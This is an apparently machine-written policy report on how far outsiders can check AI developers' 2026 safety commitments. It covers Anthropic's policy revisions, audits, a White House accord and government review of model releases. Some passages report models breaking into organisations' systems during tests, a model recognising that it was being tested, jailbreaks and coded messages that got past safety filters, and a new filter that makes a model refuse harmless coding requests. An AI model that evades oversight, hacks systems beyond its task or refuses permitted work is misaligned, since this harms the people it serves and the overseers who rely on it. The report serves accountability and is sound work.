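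These percentages are less exact than they look. Anthropic's Claude models did the initial classification and all the reliability checks, and Zhu made the final decisions. No other person classified the changes independently, and Anthropic is one of the developers under study. When checking a sample, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. However, they put the share of unidentifiable changes in that sample at 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%, so the broad result does not depend on a few disputed cases. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write these explanations may simply prefer to describe what is new.

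The 64% also excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a "redline", a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, but that readers could not identify two of them from Anthropic's two written summaries.

Disclosing a change to a commitment does not show that the change is a good one. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and it published a redline of the changes. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to such people but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met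 the old one. Anthropic said the new threshold better matched the danger it was worried about. That may be right, but the company made the change when its models were already close to the old threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most important revision so far on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions of its policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pause if its safeguards were not good enough. Version 3 dropped that pledge. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of other companies from the stricter standard it thought the whole industry should meet, which Anthropic no longer promised to meet alone.

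Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also argued that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

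The argument has some force. A pause by one company does little good if several others are only a few months behind, and a company misleads people if it maintains a pledge it knows it would not keep. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepted the second point and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow. But it raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also noted that the roadmaps and risk reports Anthropic introduced at the same time still relied largely on the company's account of itself.

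A harder objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going, because a company is then most tempted to continue. If Anthropic pauses only if its competitors do, and they apply the same rule, no company will pause. Stelling and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in other frameworks, several of which measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry.

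Anthropic also made it hard to see exactly what had changed. It published redlines for most of its revisions but not for this one, the largest. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened the policy and only four strengthened it. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but readers could not have identified 58 of the changes from that explanation. For example, Anthropic did not mention there that it had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

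Anthropic revised its policy rather than breaching it. Earlier versions had allowed changes and had warned that Anthropic might make them if other developers did not make similar commitments. By Anthropic's own assessment, none of its models had required it to pause. But the timing weakens its position, because it loosened the policy just as its tests were becoming less able to show whether the stricter duties applied. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research.

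In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and in November it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though it no longer had a unilateral pledge to do so. The company was evidently still willing to slow down, but in February outsiders had lost a way to predict when it would and a text they could quote if it did not.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

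From May 2025, Anthropic released its strongest models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. In its risk report of 14 August, the company disclosed that until April 2026 those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers for use in training. Nobody outside the company could have found this failure by reading its policies.

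About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that someone seeking to misuse the models could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. The access came from a setting intended only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached the staff and systems that look for misuse.

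After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the lapse had increased the danger. The review is reassuring but not conclusive, because Sonnet 5 may have missed conversations that mattered.

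Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and rated the relevant risk "very low". In August it corrected that rating to "low" and acknowledged that in February it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out, the new report rated no category of risk above "low", so the correction was small on Anthropic's own scale.

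The same report described a second failure on the same platforms. In April, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters, while Anthropic was limiting official access to vetted organisations. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. No one had stolen the weights or customer data.

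No product launch in August required Anthropic to revisit its February assessment, so it might never have published a correction without a regular risk report. But the report came about four months after Anthropic had closed the gap.

### Promises that outsiders cannot follow

Nearly every promise in the table that has a clear outcome was a promise to publish something, which outsiders can check. They can't see whether a filter is running on a contractor's screen, so before August 2026 anyone compiling such a table would have had no reason to record a promise to run one as broken. A count of kept promises is therefore a poor measure of whether developers keep the promises that protect people most directly.

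Developers also choose many of their own targets. In April, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two goals on its safety roadmap: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It could meet the first goal just by starting the projects. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which will be a better test of whether it keeps its commitments.

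A company that reports its own failures can look worse than one that stays silent. Anthropic appears in more than half of the table's rows, largely because it makes and documents more specific commitments than its competitors. According to The Next Web, no other developer had published anything comparable about lapses in its own safeguards. The others may have had no such lapses, not looked for them, or kept them private.

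Even a candid company chooses what to disclose. In the review *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the August disclosures, many of them voluntary, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic withheld one incident completely. It had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal records, and it published the model's criticism that this incident was among the most informative about how its models behave and that a less detailed account could have been included.

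Companies sometimes discover their own failures only because another company reports one first. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, summarised the company's answers about incidents during its security tests. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in the answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

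Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence on the developer, but only for what they examine. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February risk report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. The missing filters concerned biological weapons, which that review did not cover. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, but by mid-August it had not done so.

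## How outsiders can check a commitment

Release commitments usually mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they cannot, and checking each kind takes different evidence, available to different people. Anyone could confirm that OpenAI published its six-month report on GPT-2 on time, but no outsider could have confirmed that Anthropic's biological filters were running on the platforms its contractors used.

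### Five things to check

| What to check | Evidence needed | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The document appeared on time | The promise and a dated copy of the document | Anyone |
| It contains what the developer promised | The same two texts, side by side | Anyone, if the promise was specific |
| The developer ran the tests as described | Test records, settings and the exact version of the model | Staff and evaluators with inside access; other testers can repeat some of the tests |
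| The conclusion follows from the results | The full results and a standard set in advance | Expert readers if the results are public, otherwise reviewers who see the full text |
| Nothing important is missing | The developer's raw records, including those it has not examined | Staff, and investigators who can choose where to look, but nobody completely |

A report can pass the first four checks and still mislead. Anthropic's first risk report did, because Anthropic had overlooked its contractors' platforms. Even a flawless review of the report's reasoning would have missed that gap.

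Developers also leave things out because they have not understood them. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI companies' decisions by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), recounts a UN scientific panel's findings on the incidents at OpenAI between May and July. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, which nobody had gone through before, and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

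### Dated copies and change logs

A developer can edit a web page without leaving any sign of the change, so outsiders who want to check a commitment need a dated copy that somebody else keeps, such as one in the Internet Archive. A developer's own change log is easier to read, but the developer decides what goes into it. Zhu compared successive safety frameworks and found many changes that the developers' explanations had not disclosed.

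System cards also change after release. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of the model's tests. Anyone judging the decision to release needs the launch-day version, because the later one contains warnings that the first customers did not have.

### What a hash can prove

Sometimes a developer has to keep a document secret but wants to prove later that it existed. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a completely different one beginning 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, and there is no known practical way to recover a text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

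The coded fingerprints in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws are hashes. Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw and describes it in a file as a memory error in line 340 of a program. It publishes the file's hash in the ledger but keeps the file secret, so attackers learn nothing useful. After the program's maintainers fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. Changing "340" to "341" would produce a different hash, so a match shows that Anthropic had written exactly that description by the day the hash appeared.

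A very short description would be unsafe because an attacker could hash likely descriptions until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

The proof shows only that the document existed by a certain date, and only if someone other than Anthropic recorded when the hash appeared. It doesn't show that the flaw is real, since a report of a false alarm can be hashed too. It also doesn't show what Anthropic left out, and the ledger lists only a fraction of the possible flaws that the company's models have found.

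A developer could also publish the hashes of several contradictory documents and later reveal only the one that makes it look good. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes and asking about any documents the developer has not revealed. A promise to reveal every document by a set date would make the ledger stronger evidence.

Developers could use the same method for release decisions. A company can't publish its test questions on biological weapons, but it could publish a hash of the questions and the pass mark before testing a model. A regulator who later saw the test could confirm that nobody had made it easier after seeing the score.

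### Redaction and outside reviewers

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of a risk report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), discusses models that developers use for their own research. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's plans and push its competitors to speed up. The paper recommends publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. Developers can publish some facts after a delay.

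Redaction often removes what a reader needs to judge whether the conclusion follows. A developer may state in a summary that monitoring catches most sabotage, but withhold the rate and the kinds of sabotage that it missed. Readers also cannot tell whether a gap hides something dangerous or embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot fully remove a developer's worry about its reputation, so developers still have a reason to redact too much.

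Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer give a reason and a time limit for everything it withholds, and never hide that a record exists. Anthropic did part of this in August, when it disclosed that it had left one incident out of its risk report.

An outside reviewer can read what the public can't and report whether the redactions are fair. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received existing internal documents and questioned the company in writing and in conversation. Existing documents are better evidence than a text prepared for the reviewer, because they weren't written to persuade an outsider. But METR still depended on Anthropic to hand over the right ones.

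Reviewers can learn more by testing a safeguard than by reading about it. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with such access can choose what to examine, so they are more likely than readers of a report to find what it leaves out. The public gains only if the evaluators may publish what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can warn about a decision but cannot stop it.

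### Government institutes and independent testers

How much a tester can check depends on access, time and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, versions of their filters that were unavailable to customers. The testers found universal jailbreaks, coded messages that got past the filters, and ways to hide instructions in material the model reads. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

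Testing shortly before a launch leaves little time to deal with surprises. The UK institute's simulations of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, which came out almost a month after the release, might not have fitted into a few days of early access. But the institute published its results, so customers and OpenAI's competitors could read them. If testers may report only to the developer, their findings can help improve the model, but outsiders can't use them to check whether the developer kept its commitment.

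Even with good terms, a tester may learn little if the model recognises the test, as Apollo Research found with Astra.

### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees can see what the company left out of its documents. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pushed for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. System cards and risk reports would not normally contain such emails.

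Staff warnings differ in what they can prove. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His opinion is informed, but it is about the whole industry, so outsiders can't use it to check a particular promise. An email showing that a manager skipped a required test would prove that the laboratory broke a promise to run it.

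Employees who speak up risk their careers, so staff may stay silent only because they are afraid. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers record every objection before a decision, and that an outside supervisor read the full record while the public sees a summary without the objectors' names. A junior engineer could then oppose a release without being publicly identified. The record would also show whether the objection came early enough to change anything.

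### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. The agreement, which Microsoft did not sign, would bring outside checkers into all six companies. The White House also calls it an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The company signatories were Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI, which is part of SpaceX).

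The text is less than 400 words long. As Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out, each company is to take four steps:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
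2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of its board of directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Some of the companies already did some of what the agreement calls for, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI's board, for example, had a Safety and Security Committee. The agreement's main contribution is that six competitors accepted an outside auditor in identical wording.

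Trump's AI deal has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that ignored the deal. He considered the audit its most powerful part but did not expect it to stop incidents. He also thought that companies could not simply dismiss such a code while demands for regulation were growing.

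Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Musk spoke of "grading each other's homework". The four steps do not provide for such checks. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but none gained the right to inspect another.

The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The right-hand column adds what outsiders would need in order to check each one.

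| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's leader and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the terms of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards |
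| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee, which would judge whether the company was keeping to the agreement | The date, the members and their conclusions |

Only the roadmap is public by nature, so a company could meet every other deadline without outsiders being able to confirm it. The wording about the board is also weak. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company that held no meeting could say it had tried.

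The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards the auditors will test against are due. The board committees must review compliance by the same day the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first board reviews could therefore take place before any audit is finished.

The agreement also does not govern release decisions. A company has to fix the problems an auditor finds, but none of the four steps requires it to postpone a launch until it has done so.

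### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the Washington agreement. Google and Meta signed only the Washington agreement, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

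The phrase "where appropriate" makes the promise to test almost impossible to break, unless somebody other than the developer decides what is appropriate. The Joint Commitment is firmer because it has no such exception and its signatories now have a date for hiring an auditor. But its auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which they could do without testing what a new model can do. The four steps in Washington do not include sharing alerts, which could help other companies find the same fault in their own systems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

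On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had already made a stricter proposal, calling for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. France, the United States, the United Kingdom and China did not sign that declaration.

### Who pays the auditor, sets the scope and sees the result

The Joint Commitment requires an "independent" auditor without defining the word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the commitment does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from rules favouring accredited firms like it, but the text does leave these points unspecified.

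Under the agreement, the developer hires its own auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count that auditor as independent, because they require that the developer neither pay nor supervise the checker. Desai accepts payment by the client, as is normal in audits of company accounts, but wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews. Disclosure would expose the worst conflicts, such as an auditor assessing controls it had helped design, but would do less to reduce the ordinary pressure on a firm that wants the client to rehire it next year.

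Having someone else choose the auditor, such as a neutral board like the one *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed for early access, would reduce that pressure. Public funding also helps, but a government institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for access still risks losing that access if it publishes bad news.

The scope of an audit can matter more than the auditor's payment. An honest auditor who examines only what the contract covers may write a favourable report even if the main danger lies outside it. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, did not cover the biological filters. Desai warns that customers may mistake such a limited finding for approval of the whole system, and wants reports to state what the auditor excluded.

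The auditor also needs the right skills. AI specialists know how models behave and how attackers work, while accountants and security auditors know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures. Desai cites an early attempt to combine the two, a new service that joins a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Even quarterly testing may be too slow for the leading developers, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

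The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four steps requires anyone to publish it. A conscientious committee could make good use of a critical report, but the public would know only what the company chose to disclose. Publishing the auditor's name, the scope, the exclusions and the serious findings would let outsiders judge the audit without giving attackers detailed instructions.

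### A checkable commitment

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to answer questions about control with a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. They don't accept a job title or a committee as an answer, because nobody can later ask a committee why it said yes. A release commitment also needs to state which models it covers, what happens if nobody decides, and what the developer will publish.

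In April 2026, Anthropic promised not to release models like Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had strong enough safeguards. This promise shows the difference. The dates and numbers in the rewritten version are only illustrations.

| Part | Anthropic's promise | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A model as capable as Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, and any Anthropic model that scores at least as high on a named hacking test |
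| Date | None | No public release before 6 July 2026 |
| Test | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Outside testers attack the safeguards for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak; fewer than 5% of a fixed set of harmful requests succeed; Anthropic publishes a hash of the set in April |
| Decision-maker | Not named | Dario Amodei, who signs a written decision |
| Default outcome | Not stated | Without a signed decision and a passed test, access stays limited to partners |
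| Publication | No duty to publish the safeguard results | Anthropic publishes all results, including failures, at least seven days before release; the testers may publish their own account without its approval |

To meet the demand for a tested way to stop a release, Anthropic could rehearse withdrawing access to the model while an outside observer watches.

Whether a developer has kept a commitment can depend on how the commitment defines the model. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the general public. It released Fable 5, so a promise that named only Mythos Preview would have remained unbroken whatever safeguards Fable 5 had.

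Under the rewritten promise, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 on 9 June, even if the safeguards had already passed. It would have lost 27 days of sales. In return, the report on Project Glasswing would have been due by the earliest possible release date, and readers of the company's 2 June announcement would have known which tests remained.

A pass mark set in April might prove wrong, and OpenAI has had to retire faulty tests. Anthropic could keep the right to change the mark if it published the new one, with its reasons, before the testers began. Outsiders could then compare the new mark with an archived copy of the old promise to see whether Anthropic had made the test easier.

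## US government review before release

Even a precisely worded commitment leaves the developer to decide when to release a model. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. Its formal role is modest. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to share their most capable models up to 30 days early. But within four weeks of the signing, before the order's procedure existed, officials had caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third.

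### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

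Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

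CAISI has no power to delay a release, so a developer could launch a model regardless of what CAISI finds. NIST said the aims of the agreements were to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about what AI can do.

The public also learns little from the tests. Reuters, in a story ARY News carried as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the Commerce Department's page about the May agreements was gone. Neither the department nor the White House answered its questions. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, from the minor financial site Value The Markets, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross later told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. If that is right, CAISI can no longer publish results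 that outsiders can use, as the UK institute did for GPT-6 Astra.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May that would have given the government a preview of up to 90 days, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and cites reports that technology executives had objected. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

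The signed text is Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
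2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to that access.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

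The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to partners, though summaries often describe it as 30 days before release. A developer releasing a model to its partners on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. In effect, the order adds a new first access tier for the government alone. It does not specify how long after the partners the public gets access.

The order sets no condition that a model must meet before release. The developer can go ahead after 30 days even if officials have reached no view, and the order does not specify what should happen if they find something alarming. Thirty days is also tight. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm that GPT-6 Astra was Critical after first suspecting it, even though its own staff were testing its own model. Officials with a finished benchmark may work faster, but a developer would still have little time to fix a fault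 and have the model retested.

Choosing partners jointly could help address a weakness of Anthropic's early programme, which gave large companies access to Mythos before small ones. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under the first, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that this concedes little, because the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing or new statute. The clause also prevents officials only from using that section as a source of licensing power. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and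 the Commerce Department used such an authority against Anthropic ten days after the order.

Under the second clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly classed its model as covered could not use the order as grounds to sue.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it had launched the two models. The letter required the company to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not cover US citizens, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

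The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gathered that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, had found the jailbreak. Amazon's security team reported it to the White House, according to accounts that InfoQ (2026) summarised.

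Anthropic later gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

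If those tests are accurate, the shutdown removed almost no hacking ability from the world. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own technical account. Officials did not have the results on 12 June, only a report that someone had bypassed the protections on a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. A brief stop while experts checked the report would have been easy to defend, but 18 days is harder to justify for a technique that, as far as anyone has shown, gave access to things cheaper models could already do.

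Anthropic wrote that it had worked with US officials and others to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before the launch. This testing gave the company no assurance that the release would stand.

Access came back in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
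| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Reuters saw the letter, and DW relayed that the department had dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

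Anthropic made one change to the product, adding a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the government's own specialists had less reason for alarm than the directive implied.

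The company also made broader promises to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. The early access goes further than the order in one respect, because officials can test the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

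There was no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. Developers benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so officials would need to check the scores themselves. A shared scale would still give companies some warning of what could get their products withdrawn.

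### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the regulations support it.

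*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, described the letter's legal basis as "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and named no military use. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

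The larger difficulty is that letting foreign customers use a model may not count as an "export". Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic would probably make one if it gave a French engineer in San Francisco the weights of Fable 5. But a French customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets only an answer, not the weights or the code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

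The government's best counterargument is that access may let a foreign company obtain much of what the weights contain through distillation, which involves sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to an older practice, reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. Engineers can do this laboriously, but the regulations still don't treat sharing the compiled version as a deemed export.

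Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more favourable to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also said that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The department's letter did not rely on that theory, because it restricted the models rather than particular answers.

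The Trump administration had made its own case harder in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on the challenge.

### GPT-5.6, June to July

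On 26 June, the day the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had told officials beforehand about its plans and the models' capabilities. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote, in a statement that the think tank Center for American Progress quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

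OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part in the preview. Some headlines went further and described these first customers as approved by Trump, but telling officials who has access is different from letting them choose. Officials did evidently have a say in when the preview could end. On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", and the company set the general release for 9 July.

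The request went beyond the order. The order's 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order gives the government no role in deciding how long the public must wait after that. Trusted partners already had GPT-5.6, and the request delayed its release to everyone else. The framework meant to govern such arrangements was not due for more than a month.

| | The order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
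|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for government involvement | A result on a classified cyber benchmark | A report of a jailbreak | No published test |
| Who acts | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | The Commerce Department | Administration officials |
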